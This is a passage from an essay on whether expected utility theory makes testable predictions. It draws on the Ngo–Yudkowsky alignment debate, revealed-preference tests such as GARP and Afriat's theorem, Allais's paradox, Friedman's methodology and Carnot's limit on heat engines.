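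The simple formula is slightly off for wasps. When brothers often mate with sisters, the wasps' genetics make a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, so she should have somewhat fewer sons than the formula predicts. Hamilton later worked out the correction, which lowers the predicted proportion of sons for two mothers from 25 to about 21 per cent. In the 1980s Allen Herre counted the offspring of wasps that breed inside figs in Panama. The mothers usually die in the fig, so he could count them too. The proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, roughly but not exactly as the theory predicted.

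This is close to what Ngo was asking for. It also resembles utility theory more than Alexander's mole-rat example does, because it treats each mother as if she were maximising a quantity. But Hamilton specified that quantity before anyone counted the broods, and he took it from the theory of natural selection. If Werren's wasps had laid mostly daughters in pupae already full of another wasp's daughters, nobody could have saved the formula by claiming that the wasps preferred daughters.

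## Does utility theory rule anything out?

Unlike Hamilton's account of the wasps, utility theory by itself doesn't specify which outcomes a chooser prefers. If an animal or machine does something odd, a defender of the theory can reply that it wanted to do that, and no behaviour could prove the defender wrong.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a robot lying on the floor twitches left, left again, and then right. It could have made eight different sequences of three twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to the sequence it made and 0 to the other seven, the robot got the most utility it could. The trick works for any system, however complicated. Let h be the whole history of the world up to some moment and a an action, and define

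U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system then receives a utility of 1 at every step, and a system that ever acted differently would receive less. Chance makes no difference, because this utility depends only on how the system responds to whatever has happened.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah set out this construction in 2018, though he wasn't the first to notice it. Yudkowsky had argued that strong enough optimisation should remove any incoherence that humans could predict, so a very capable AI should look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Some readers concluded that such an AI must also pursue goals in the world, and so might be dangerous. Shah replied that the twitching robot also maximises expected utility and is not dangerous. He thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but that this was a prediction about people and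 the theorems do not support it.

The same construction lets us describe Ann, the collector who lost a dollar by trading in a circle, as maximizing utility. We can give a utility of 1 to the history in which she makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. Owning painting A at the start and owning it after three trades are then different outcomes, so her preferences no longer form a circle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this because it doesn't specify whether an outcome is a painting or the entire history of the universe.

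### Snapshots and histories

Ngo took up the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), two years before he asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions. He mostly agreed with Shah, but he thought the answer depended on whether an outcome is the state of the world at one instant or a world-trajectory, meaning the way the universe plays out from beginning to end. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, she has paid $150 to end up where she began, when she could have stayed put, but if they are trajectories, she may prefer making the round trip to staying.

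Restricting outcomes to states would give the theory some content, but Ngo saw three difficulties. First, no theorem requires a chooser to keep the same utility function over time. Second, the restriction excludes ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world at one moment can't show whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Third, the traveller never returns to quite the same state. She is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt, and caring enormously about sunburn would not violate the theorems. Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to use Shah's openly subjective notion of "goal-directedness" instead. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the essay's overall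 argument.

The third difficulty affects every science. No two swings of a pendulum start from the same state of the universe either. A physicist who times them assumes that the date and the colour of the walls make no difference, and she may discover that something else she ignored, such as the temperature, does. An investigator can likewise assume that sunburn doesn't matter to the traveller and then see whether the traveller's choices fit. Describing the author's goal requires an outcome that extends over time, but not the whole history of the universe. The outcome could be the number of years in which somebody read the book, and plenty of behaviour would be inconsistent with maximising that.

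### Looking inside, and counting resources

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a reply to Shah, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that behaviour isn't the only evidence about preferences. She imagined an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. Judging only by behaviour, an observer can always say that the program likes this sequence of deals. But if the program internally values both money and a better membership, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, and the program or its makers have a reason to correct it.

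Grace also objected that even if coherence excludes no behaviour, as Shah had shown, it could still make some behaviour much more likely. If somebody corrects the assistant, it will probably become thriftier about buying gym memberships, and it is very unlikely to start liking convoluted deals. She was cautious about how strong the pressure towards coherence is, because humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

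Her reply works best for systems whose preferences we can find out in some other way, for example by reading a program or asking a person. We have much less evidence about a bacterium's preferences. Other critics of the triviality argument suggest naming a resource, such as money, food or energy, and assuming that the system doesn't value spending it for its own sake. If the system could have got everything else it got while spending less of the resource, it wasted some. We could still invent a utility function that rewards the waste, but the assumption rules it out. The assumption is often plausible because of how the system came about. Natural selection removes animals that burn food running in circles, and training that rewards an AI for results has a similar effect.

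### How economists make the theory refutable

Economists have used an assumption of this kind for decades. They need it even when the outcomes are clearly defined, such as baskets of fruit. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits any record of purchases, because any choice is optimal for a shopper who likes all baskets equally. Economists therefore assume that adding fruit to a basket always raises its utility.

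A purchase can then show that a shopper strictly prefers one basket to another, not just that she likes it at least as much. If she buys X when Y costs less, she must strictly prefer X, because she could have bought Y and spent the change on more fruit. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how the test developed from there. Samuelson's original condition was that a shopper who reveals a preference for X over Y should not reveal a preference for Y over X on another occasion. That can miss circles of three, like Ann's, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to circles of any length. The later version that Hal Varian named GARP, which Katzen and colleagues applied to worms, also allows for ties. It forbids any circle of baskets in which the shopper reveals each to be at least as good as the next and at least one of these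 preferences is strict.

A shopper with $8 to spend each day can violate GARP in two purchases. On the first day, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and she buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. The next day the prices are swapped, and she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

| Prices | 2 apples and 3 oranges | 3 apples and 2 oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | $7 | $8 (bought) |

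On the first day she could have had the second basket plus an extra apple, so she must strictly prefer the first basket. On the second day she could have had the first basket plus an extra orange, so she must strictly prefer the second. No utility function that increases with fruit is consistent with both preferences. She bought more of each fruit when it was expensive, which might make sense if she enjoyed paying high prices. But then the price would be part of the outcome, and the investigator has said that only the fruit counts.

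Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function obeys GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that if a finite record of purchases obeys GARP, some increasing utility function fits all of it. He showed that one can then give each purchase t a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which is roughly the value of an extra dollar at that time, so that every pair of purchases s and t satisfies

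u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

For the inconsistent shopper, the bracket is 7 − 8 = −1 both times, so u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding these gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible when λ(1) and λ(2) are both positive.

Suppose she had instead bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on the first day, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on the second. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, so she would have passed. Afriat's method also produces a utility function for her, which values any basket at the lower of its costs on the two days. Both of her baskets are worth 8, and nothing she could have afforded on either day is worth more.

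The theorem also implies that we can't use a record of purchases like this to test Bernoulli's claim that extra units of something add less and less utility. If any increasing utility function fits the record, so does one in which each extra unit of a fruit adds no more utility than the last.

### Near misses

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and somebody who chooses almost perfectly can fail it. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a failure is. It counts one basket as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. In the example, the other basket always cost $7 and she always spent $8. If 8e is greater than 7, both preferences are strict and the contradiction remains. At e = 7/8 neither is strict, and the contradiction disappears. The index is the highest value of e at which the purchases pass, so hers is 0.875.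 Her purchases fit the theory if we suppose that she overlooks savings of up to an eighth of her budget. A shopper who spent everything on the more expensive fruit each day would score only 0.5, because each of her baskets would have cost $4 on the other day.

Federico Echenique and two colleagues measured inconsistency with a money pump instead. A dealer could buy each basket for $7 on the day the shopper passes it over and sell it to her for $8 on the day she wants it. He would make $2 on sales of $16, which is also an eighth. The two measures can differ because the money-pump index averages over all the circles in a shopper's record, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain.

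### Would a random shopper pass?

Passing GARP means little if almost anyone would pass. Suppose the shopper has $8 one day and $12 the next, at the same prices. She could not have afforded her $12 basket with $8, so she cannot contradict herself. If we graph each budget as a line through all the baskets that use up the money, the two lines never cross. Household records covering many years can have the same problem if incomes grow a lot while relative prices change little.

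The power of a test is the chance that it would reject the theory if the theory were false. To calculate it, we have to assume how people would choose in that case. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark that economists still use, a shopper who picks at random from all the baskets that use up her budget. If the shop sells fractions of fruit, the two $8 budgets in the earlier example cross at 2⅔ apples and 2⅔ oranges. A random shopper contradicts herself only if she buys more than 2⅔ of the dearer fruit on both days. She can afford up to 4 of it, so the chance is one in three on each day and one in nine on both.

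The test therefore has a power of only 11 per cent, so a shopper who passes it has shown very little. If she faces each budget ten times, the power rises to about 97 per cent, because a random shopper then passes only if, on at least one budget, she buys less than 2⅔ of the more expensive fruit all ten times.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a score called predictive success, the proportion of real people who pass a test minus the proportion of random choosers who would. If 95 per cent of people passed the two-purchase test, the score would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If only 70 per cent passed the twenty-purchase test, the score would be 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67, which is much better evidence for the theory despite the lower pass rate.

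The same reasoning applies when economists change the theory to fit the data. They often find that a household's purchases are inconsistent with a single utility function, so many now treat a couple as two people with separate utility functions who bargain over what to buy. This is more realistic, and economists can test it with conditions similar to GARP. But it also allows purchases that the older theory forbade, so a higher pass rate is only an improvement if households buying at random wouldn't also pass.

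Bronars took his random shopper from Gary Becker, who used the idea in 1962 to show that demand can fall as prices rise even if nobody maximises utility. With $8 to spend and apples at $1, a random shopper buys anything from 0 to 8 apples, or 4 on average. If apples cost $2, she buys 2 on average. A large crowd of such shoppers would produce the downward-sloping demand curve that textbooks derive from utility, because their budgets buy fewer apples at higher prices, even though none of them has any preferences. So finding that people, or rats, buy less of something when it becomes more expensive is weak evidence that they maximise utility, for the same reason that finding a way round a regulation was weak evidence in Yudkowsky's example.

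### What risk adds

Utility theory can fail in more ways when choices involve risk, and sometimes a single choice is enough to refute it. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a person has $2 to bet on a fair coin. She can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads or a ticket that pays $2 on tails, and she buys the first. Her choice is consistent with GARP, because she might value money more when the coin lands heads. But if she cares only about the amounts and their probabilities, she has turned down an even chance of $2 for an even chance of $1.

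Allais's test is more demanding because it requires no assumption about how much anyone values money. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version of it in 1979, with sums in Israeli pounds. In the first question, 82 per cent of people chose 2,400 pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, 83 per cent chose a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 over a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. Both gambles in the second question paid nothing otherwise.

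The second question is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and independence says that removing it should make no difference. If nothing has a utility of zero, choosing the certain sum implies

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), or 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)

The popular answer to the second question implies the opposite, so no utility function can account for both.

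Kahneman and Tversky also ran a common-ratio test, which scales down both probabilities by the same factor. Given a choice between 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent of people took the certain sum. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory predicts the same preference, but 65 per cent now chose the chance of 4,000.

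Someone who answered both of Allais's questions by tossing a coin would violate independence half the time, so the number of violations alone doesn't show much. But coin-tossers would switch towards the riskier option as often as away from it, whereas most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents switched in the same direction. Carelessness doesn't explain this either, provided that each person is more likely than not to pick the option she prefers.

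Grace calls humans "insistently incoherent" on Allais's problem, which is a little strong. Kahneman and Tversky asked about hypothetical sums close to a family's monthly income. Pavlo Blavatskyy and two colleagues later reviewed dozens of experiments and found that the effect depends a good deal on the design and appears most readily with large hypothetical sums. Still, expected utility theory came from gambling and makes a definite prediction about these gambles, and under some conditions most people's choices contradict it.

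A defender can reply that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has just refused a guaranteed 2,400 pounds, so "nothing" is a different outcome in the two questions. That may well be true, but on its own it protects the theory in the same way as the appeal to the traveller's sunburn. To get a prediction from the theory again, the defender would have to measure how much this regret matters to the person in one pair of gambles and then use the same figure in another.

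### What to settle before a test

A description of outcomes can be too coarse as well as too fine. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who avoids taking the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when the choice is between small and medium, but takes the medium one if the host also offers a large slice. These choices are inconsistent if the outcomes are only slices of cake, but consistent if the outcomes also include whether the guest took the largest slice. The theory still forbids many other choices under this finer description. But the investigator has to list the outcomes before seeing any choices, because adding manners to the list only after the theory fails does not test it.

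Investigators also need a reason for assuming that more or less of a good is better. A shopper who is sick of apples doesn't want more of them, and she may violate GARP only because the investigator assumed she did. We can usually ask people what they want. Anyone who applies the theory to a bacterium has to specify which molecules the cell benefits from having more of, without looking at the behaviour under test.

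Repeating the fruit budgets ten times raised the power of the test to 97 per cent, but only assuming that one utility function governs all twenty purchases. A shopper who eats between purchases may want different things by the end. If the theory allows her tastes to change whenever she seems inconsistent, each purchase can have its own utility function and no record of her purchases can refute the theory. The investigator can shuffle the order of the budgets and offer the first one again at the end to see whether she chooses as she did before. It's also legitimate to let preferences vary with something measurable, such as the hours since her last meal, if the investigator states the rule in advance.

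Even a consistent chooser makes mistakes, so the test has to allow for some error, but a larger allowance makes it weaker. If we accept any efficiency index of 0.875 or above, the inconsistent shopper just passes. The power of the two-purchase test falls from one in nine to one in sixteen, because a random shopper now has to buy more than 3 of the pricier fruit on both days to fail. With ten purchases on each budget, the power falls from 97 to about 89 per cent, which is still fairly high. But if we accept any index of 0.5 or above, every possible set of purchases from these two budgets passes.

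## Testing a theorem and testing whether it applies

Afriat's theorem applies only to records that obey GARP, so a shopper who violates GARP shows that the theorem doesn't cover her shopping, not that it is false. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in the comments under his conversation with Ngo. He suspected that Ngo was putting probability theory and Newtonian gravity "into the same bucket", though they are very different kinds of idea.

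Newton's law of gravity could have been false. Gravity might have weakened with the cube of the distance, and astronomers had to observe the planets to learn that it doesn't. The rules of probability, by contrast, are proved from a few axioms. Rolling a die can show that the die is loaded, but not that the proofs are wrong. Yudkowsky treats expected utility like probability, so he thought it was a mistake to demand evidence for it like the discovery of Neptune. He compared this to asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful by showing some valuable object it had produced, as if calculus were alchemy. He thought Ngo should have asked how we know that "this empirical thing ends up looking like it's close to the abstraction".

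Another commenter, Vaniver, could not imagine a universe in which addition is wrong. Vaniver thought it was reasonable to ask how anyone could tell that a theory is relevant to a domain, but thought that asking what the theory predicts was the wrong approach.

Geometry shows the difference. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around the world from each other, has three right angles. Euclid's proof is still valid, because it assumes a flat surface and the Earth's surface is curved. For a triangular piece of land of 100 square kilometres, the angles exceed 180 degrees by only half a second of arc, which is too little to notice. For a triangle the size of France, the excess is about three quarters of a degree. Whether Euclid's geometry applies to a piece of land depends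 on how big it is and how much error is acceptable.

### Is the abstraction well defined?

Ngo replied that they first had to ask whether the abstraction makes sense at all. Yudkowsky had an abstraction in his head that Ngo lacked. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that it followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change the markets they are about. Ngo's main complaint about such theories is that nobody has defined them well enough, outside special cases, to make reliable predictions. He is less concerned that they fit the facts badly. He saw no such problem when physicists apply calculus to mechanics, because the application is so clearly defined.

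His comparison with fluid dynamics and the economy shows that a theory's quantities may be undefined in a new domain. To predict whether water will flow smoothly through a pipe, engineers multiply the water's speed by the pipe's diameter and divide by the water's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density). If the result is below about 2,000, the flow is smooth, and well above that it usually becomes turbulent. The claim that a stock market is turbulent in this sense is neither true nor false until someone says what the market's diameter and viscosity are.

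Cultural evolution comes closer to being usable. Songs vary, people copy them, and some spread more than others. A biologist can count a wasp's offspring, but a song may borrow from twenty older ones, and it's unclear how many offspring each of those has had. Researchers have to settle this before they can use the equations of natural selection to draw definite conclusions about music.

One commenter thought that natural selection was as inevitable as arithmetic, and that after matching a few systems to the theory it was somewhat unnecessary to repeat the work for every new one. Another replied that whether the differences between members of a breeding population are heritable is an empirical question. In 1903 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen reported a case in which they were not. He used self-fertilising beans, so the plants in each line were genetically almost identical. When he planted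 the largest and smallest beans from a line separately, their offspring had the same average size. Selection had no effect because the differences in size came from growing conditions. This result did not contradict the theory of natural selection, but it showed that selecting for size would not make those beans bigger.

### When the derivation is strong

dxu thought that the case for some theories is so strong that their record of predictions hardly matters. One example was the conservation of energy. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, for physical laws of a very general form, energy is conserved if the laws stay the same over time. Before learning this, a person might imagine a universe just like ours except that energy isn't conserved. Afterwards, dxu said, the idea no longer makes sense. A critic would have to find a mistake in the derivation, or show that the laws of physics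 lack the property it starts from.

The expansion of the universe stretches light from distant galaxies on its way to us. A photon whose wavelength has doubled has half its original energy, and on a common reading of general relativity the other half hasn't gone anywhere. The simple conservation law doesn't hold here because an expanding space lacks the symmetry over time that Noether's theorem requires, so the lost energy doesn't show that the theorem is wrong.

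dxu is right that a proof reduces the need for a track record, but only if we have good reason to believe the premises. Physicists have tested theirs very precisely in laboratories. For expected utility, the premises are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Whether a system's preferences satisfy them is a fact about that system, which a proof about lotteries can't supply. Where we can't inspect the premises directly, successful predictions are one of the main ways to learn whether they hold.

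### Models and hypotheses

The philosopher Ronald Giere built an account of science around this distinction. In *Explaining Science* (1988) he treated a model as an abstract object that satisfies its equations by definition. Two imaginary particles obey Newton's law of gravity because the physicist defined them that way. The claim that a real system resembles the model in certain respects and to a certain degree is what he called a "theoretical hypothesis", and it can be false. One such hypothesis is that the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon are very close to those of the two particles.

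Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, makes the same point about Fisher's explanation of equal numbers of sons and daughters. In *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* he describes Fisher's model as an if/then statement. If life in a distant galaxy satisfies the model's assumptions, an equal sex ratio must evolve there. The model could have millions of applications or none, and field naturalists must find out which populations it fits. Hamilton's wasps violate Fisher's assumption of random mating, so their surplus of daughters is not evidence against Fisher's mathematics.

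The naturalist also has to measure the right thing. Strictly speaking, Fisher concluded that parents should *invest* equally in sons and daughters. Suppose a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, and a generation contains 30 sons and 60 daughters. Each son will have twice as many young as each daughter on average, which exactly makes up for the extra food, so no parent would gain by changing the mix. A naturalist who only counted the sons and daughters would wrongly conclude that the model had failed. But if a defender could explain any unequal ratio by assuming that the rarer sex takes more food to raise, no ratio could refute the model, so someone has to measure the food.

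Mathematically correct models can also reach opposite conclusions. Sober notes that biologists have many models in which sexual reproduction is an advantage and many in which it's a disadvantage. When he wrote, none of them fitted the actual mixture of sexual and asexual species.

Sober later argued in *A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection* (2011) that we can know some statements about causes by reasoning alone. One is that if trait A is fitter than trait B and both are heritable, the difference in fitness would promote the spread of A. We need evidence to show that a difference in fitness actually promoted or caused some change. Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg replied in *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?* (2011) that Sober had not shown that such statements can be both about causes and knowable by reasoning alone. Bradley sided with Sober in *A Priori Causal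 Laws* (2017) and argued that many other sciences also have causal laws that can be known this way.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution over one generation, shows how easily a mathematical truth can pass for a causal explanation:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Cov is covariance, which measures how far w and z rise together, and E is an average. Suppose two plants are 10 and 20 centimetres tall and leave one and three offspring, each the same height as its parent. The average height rises from 15 to 17.5 centimetres. The covariance is 5 and w̄ is 2, so the first term is 2.5, and the second is zero.

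The Price equation gives the same result whether a taller plant left more offspring because of its height or because it stood in better soil. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* therefore argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we add assumptions about what causes what. Fitting utilities to a chooser's behaviour likewise does not show what caused that behaviour.

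### Leaves, billiards and falling balls

Economists have had their own version of this argument since Milton Friedman defended theories with unrealistic assumptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He described a theory as partly a set of hypotheses about the world and partly a language, which works like a filing system. "Supply" and "demand" are useful headings for the market in a consumer good because few of the things that affect its price belong under both. In the stock market, a rumour of a higher tax on company profits could go under either heading, so the headings are less useful there, though still logically correct.

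Friedman also distinguished an abstract model from the rules for applying it, and thought those rules could never be complete. A chalk mark counts as a line if it represents a demand curve, a surface if it colours in a map, and a solid to the chalk manufacturer, because drawing it uses up chalk. Friedman thought that scientists learn to make these judgements by experience, much as Yudkowsky thought that people need exercises to understand expected utility. That may be true, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whose judgement to trust.

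Friedman's main argument was that we can't test a theory by asking whether its assumptions are realistic. In a vacuum, a falling body covers a distance s = ½gt², where t is the time and g is about 32 feet per second per second. A heavy, compact ball dropped from a 100-foot roof should therefore land after 2.5 seconds, and it very nearly does, even though the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. The formula fails for a feather, and also for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner. After the first 10,000 feet the ball should be moving at 800 feet per second, but air resistance would hold a baseball to around 200. We can't tell from the air pressure alone whether the air matters, so Friedman concluded that we have to check whether the predictions are accurate enough for our purpose.

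He then imagined the hypothesis that leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics, and could move instantly to any free position. It predicts that trees will have more leaves on their south side than their north side, but that the difference will be smaller or absent where something shades the south side. The hypothesis doesn't require leaves to actually know any physics. They grow better where there is more light.

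Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar argument in a 1948 paper on choices involving risk. They suggested that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that she solves the equations of motion. She doesn't solve them, but she wouldn't be an expert unless she could reach much the same result in some other way. Friedman thought that firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, because those that don't will tend to lose money and shrink.

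This defence suits the application of utility theory to simple organisms. It doesn't matter that a bacterium can't calculate expected utilities if selection has left it behaving as if it could. But the argument gives us little reason to expect the resemblance to continue in new conditions. Suppose we give the billiard player a heavier cue ball and tell her its exact weight. A player who solved the equations would adjust on her first shot, while one who had learned by practice would probably miss a few, even though the two had been indistinguishable with the old ball.

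Friedman accepted that a theory's success for one purpose doesn't guarantee its success for another. He thought success should raise our confidence, but that it was much harder to say by how much. He expected that economists could predict the effect of a cigarette tax by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, each too small to influence the price. The same assumption would have misled them during the Second World War, when the government held down cigarette prices while costs were rising. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but production rose substantially, presumably because each firm wanted to protect its brand and market share.

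The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, compares Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a road test and refusing to look at the engine. If the buyer could test the car on every journey it would ever make, he wouldn't need to look. But a road test is only a small sample, so what a mechanic finds under the hood is useful, especially if the buyer plans to drive in new conditions. Some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, but Hausman points out that somebody has to know enough about the parts to tell which ones.

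Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, objected in 1963 that unrealistic assumptions are a necessary evil, not a virtue. He thought scientists could tolerate them because, if real conditions are close enough to the assumptions, the conclusions will be approximately right. He called this principle continuity of approximation.

That usually works, but the assumptions can need to be surprisingly close to true. Suppose identical shops charge $5 for something and shoppers can compare prices for free. Any shop that charged more would lose its customers. But suppose visiting another shop takes ten cents' worth of a shopper's time. A shop can then raise its price to $5.05 without losing the people already inside. The other shops can do the same, and then all of them can do it again. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that in a simple market like this, prices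 rise to the level a monopolist would choose, however little time it takes to visit another shop. Anyone who claims that a system is close to satisfying the axioms of utility theory should therefore check that the conclusion still holds despite the remaining difference.

### What a relevance claim has to specify

A relevance claim is the claim that a particular system meets a theory's assumptions closely enough for the theory's conclusions to hold there. A complete one specifies the system, how its parts correspond to the theory's terms, how much error is acceptable, and the conditions in which the claim should hold.

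Arithmetic is an example. A farmer has 7 sheep in one pen and 5 in another, and she opens the gate between them. The system is the two flocks. Numbers correspond to headcounts, and addition corresponds to opening the gate. The tolerance is zero, because she would notice if a sheep were missing. The claim covers a period in which no sheep is born, dies or escapes. She counts 12 sheep, as predicted. If she counts 13 the next morning, she will suspect that a lamb has been born rather than doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

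Suppose a chemist mixes 50 millilitres of water with 50 millilitres of pure alcohol. She gets only about 96 millilitres, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more closely than either does alone. Her result refutes the claim that volumes add to within, say, one millilitre when she mixes these liquids, but it doesn't refute addition. The claim would have passed with a tolerance of five millilitres, and it would have been true to a much finer tolerance if she had mixed water with water. Addition also works here if the numbers stand for masses instead of volumes, since the water weighs 49.9 grams, the alcohol 39.5 and the mixture 89.4.

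The claim "Utility theory describes shoppers" leaves out nearly all of this. A complete claim would be that one shopper's weekly fruit purchases, at the marked prices, have an efficiency index of at least 0.95 as long as her income and household stay the same. That claim could easily be false, and Afriat's theorem would still be true.

### Five criteria for a sound test

The first criterion is that the investigator fixes the mapping before seeing the result. Suppose the chemist sees the 96 millilitres and says she meant mass all along. She would be right that masses add, but she chose mass because volume had failed, so her experiment hasn't tested it. She can still learn from the failure and try mass on the next mixture.

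The second is that she measures the theory's terms independently of the result they are supposed to predict. Chemists sometimes assign each liquid in a mixture a partial volume. To find it, they measure how fast the total volume grows as they add a little more of that liquid, and multiply this rate by the amount already there. The two partial volumes in the chemist's mixture add up to exactly the 96 millilitres she observed, but partial volumes would add up to the observed total for any two liquids, provided that doubling both ingredients doubles the mixture's volume. The agreement follows from the mathematics, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that volumes add. An observer makes the same mistake by working out utilities from a choice and then counting their fit with that choice as evidence for the theory.

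The third criterion is that a test should separate the theory from its rivals. The south side of a tree in Europe is warmer as well as brighter, so finding more leaves there doesn't show that they are growing towards light. A botanist could raise young trees indoors with a cool lamp on one side and a dark heater on the other. If the leaves were denser on the heater's side, that would be evidence against Friedman's hypothesis.

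The fourth criterion is that the theory can fail the test. A measuring jug marked every 10 millilitres would not do for the water and alcohol, because the chemist would probably read 96 as 100. Vagueness about where a theory applies can also keep it from failing. Friedman wrote that the assumption of a vacuum is false for a feather because the theory doesn't work for feathers, not that the theory doesn't work because the assumption is false. That reasoning is fine for discovering a formula's limits, but a formula that applies only where it works can't fail anywhere. The investigator therefore has to state the limits in other terms, such as the object's weight and size, before dropping the object.

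Finally, the result should extend to cases the investigator did not use to build the mapping. Someone who developed Friedman's hypothesis by studying oaks in Michigan could try it in New Zealand, where the sun is in the north, so the north side of a tree should have more leaves. A rule that leaves are denser on the south side would fail there. The hypothesis itself fits less well in the hot, dry parts of Australia, where the adult leaves of many eucalyptus trees hang with their edges towards the midday sun, so they catch less light at noon but lose less water.

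## Heat engines and potentials as models for testing utility

When a prediction fails, the investigator has to decide whether the theory is wrong or one of the assumptions she made in applying it is. The commenters on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation used heat engines to argue about this, since hardly anyone would give up thermodynamics because of one odd engine. Utility theory also shares some mathematics with physics, which leads to non-obvious predictions about shoppers.

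### An engine that does too much work

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine can beat a certain limit. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that it can turn into work is

1 − Tc/Th

where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvins, which count degrees from absolute zero. If the hot side is at 500 K and the cold side at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/500 = 0.4. The engine can get at most 400 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat.

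A heat engine can't turn all the heat it absorbs into work, because total entropy can't fall. When a body at a steady temperature absorbs heat, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature. Taking 1,000 joules from a hot side at 500 K lowers its entropy by 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin. The cold side, at 300 K, must gain at least that much entropy, which takes at least 600 joules, so at most 400 are left for work.

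Suppose an inventor has an engine that seems to take 1,000 joules of heat from a hot side, deliver 450 as work and release 550 to a cold side. She could use 400 of the 450 joules to run an ideal engine in reverse, as a heat pump, which would take 600 joules from the cold side and return 1,000 to the hot side. The hot side would then be unchanged, the cold side would have lost 50 joules, and she would have 50 joules of work left over. She could power a ship just by cooling the sea. Physicists call this a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. A money pump works in much the same way, with a dealer in the inventor's place.

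Vaniver would conclude that such an engine must be drawing on some unseen source, not that thermodynamics is wrong. Enough such engines would change Vaniver's mind, as would a different theory that explained both the new engines and the old observations.

This is reasonable partly because we can work out what an inspection should find. For the engine to get 450 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat, the hot side would have to be at 545 K or more, or the cold side at 275 K or less. Otherwise, something like a hidden battery must be supplying at least 50 joules each time. An inspector can check the temperatures with a thermometer and open the engine with a screwdriver to look for another energy source.

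Vaniver wrote that no *engine* can be more efficient than Carnot's, and another commenter pointed out that the limit covers only heat engines. A good electric motor turns more than 90 per cent of the energy it receives into work and needs no temperature difference. A hydrogen fuel cell at room temperature could in principle turn about 83 per cent of the energy its fuel releases into electricity. Neither contradicts Carnot's limit, because neither gets its energy as heat. The restriction to heat engines is a scope condition, a statement of which systems the theory covers. The theory can still be refuted, because we can tell whether a machine runs on heat without measuring its efficiency.

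### Fallback predictions

Wentworth reasoned similarly about bacteria. He predicted that they would not waste energy on pairs of reactions that undo each other, and thought any exception would probably turn out to do something useful that biologists had not yet understood. Adam Shimi, another AI alignment researcher, thought this sounded as if the theory would survive even if its prediction was false. He wanted to know which parts of the theory could be proved wrong, because those were the parts worth discussing.

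Wentworth answered that the second step was also a prediction, which he called a fallback prediction: if the main prediction fails, inspecting the system will reveal a specific side assumption that it violated. If biologists examined the exception and found nothing new, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory". Shimi liked this way of putting it.

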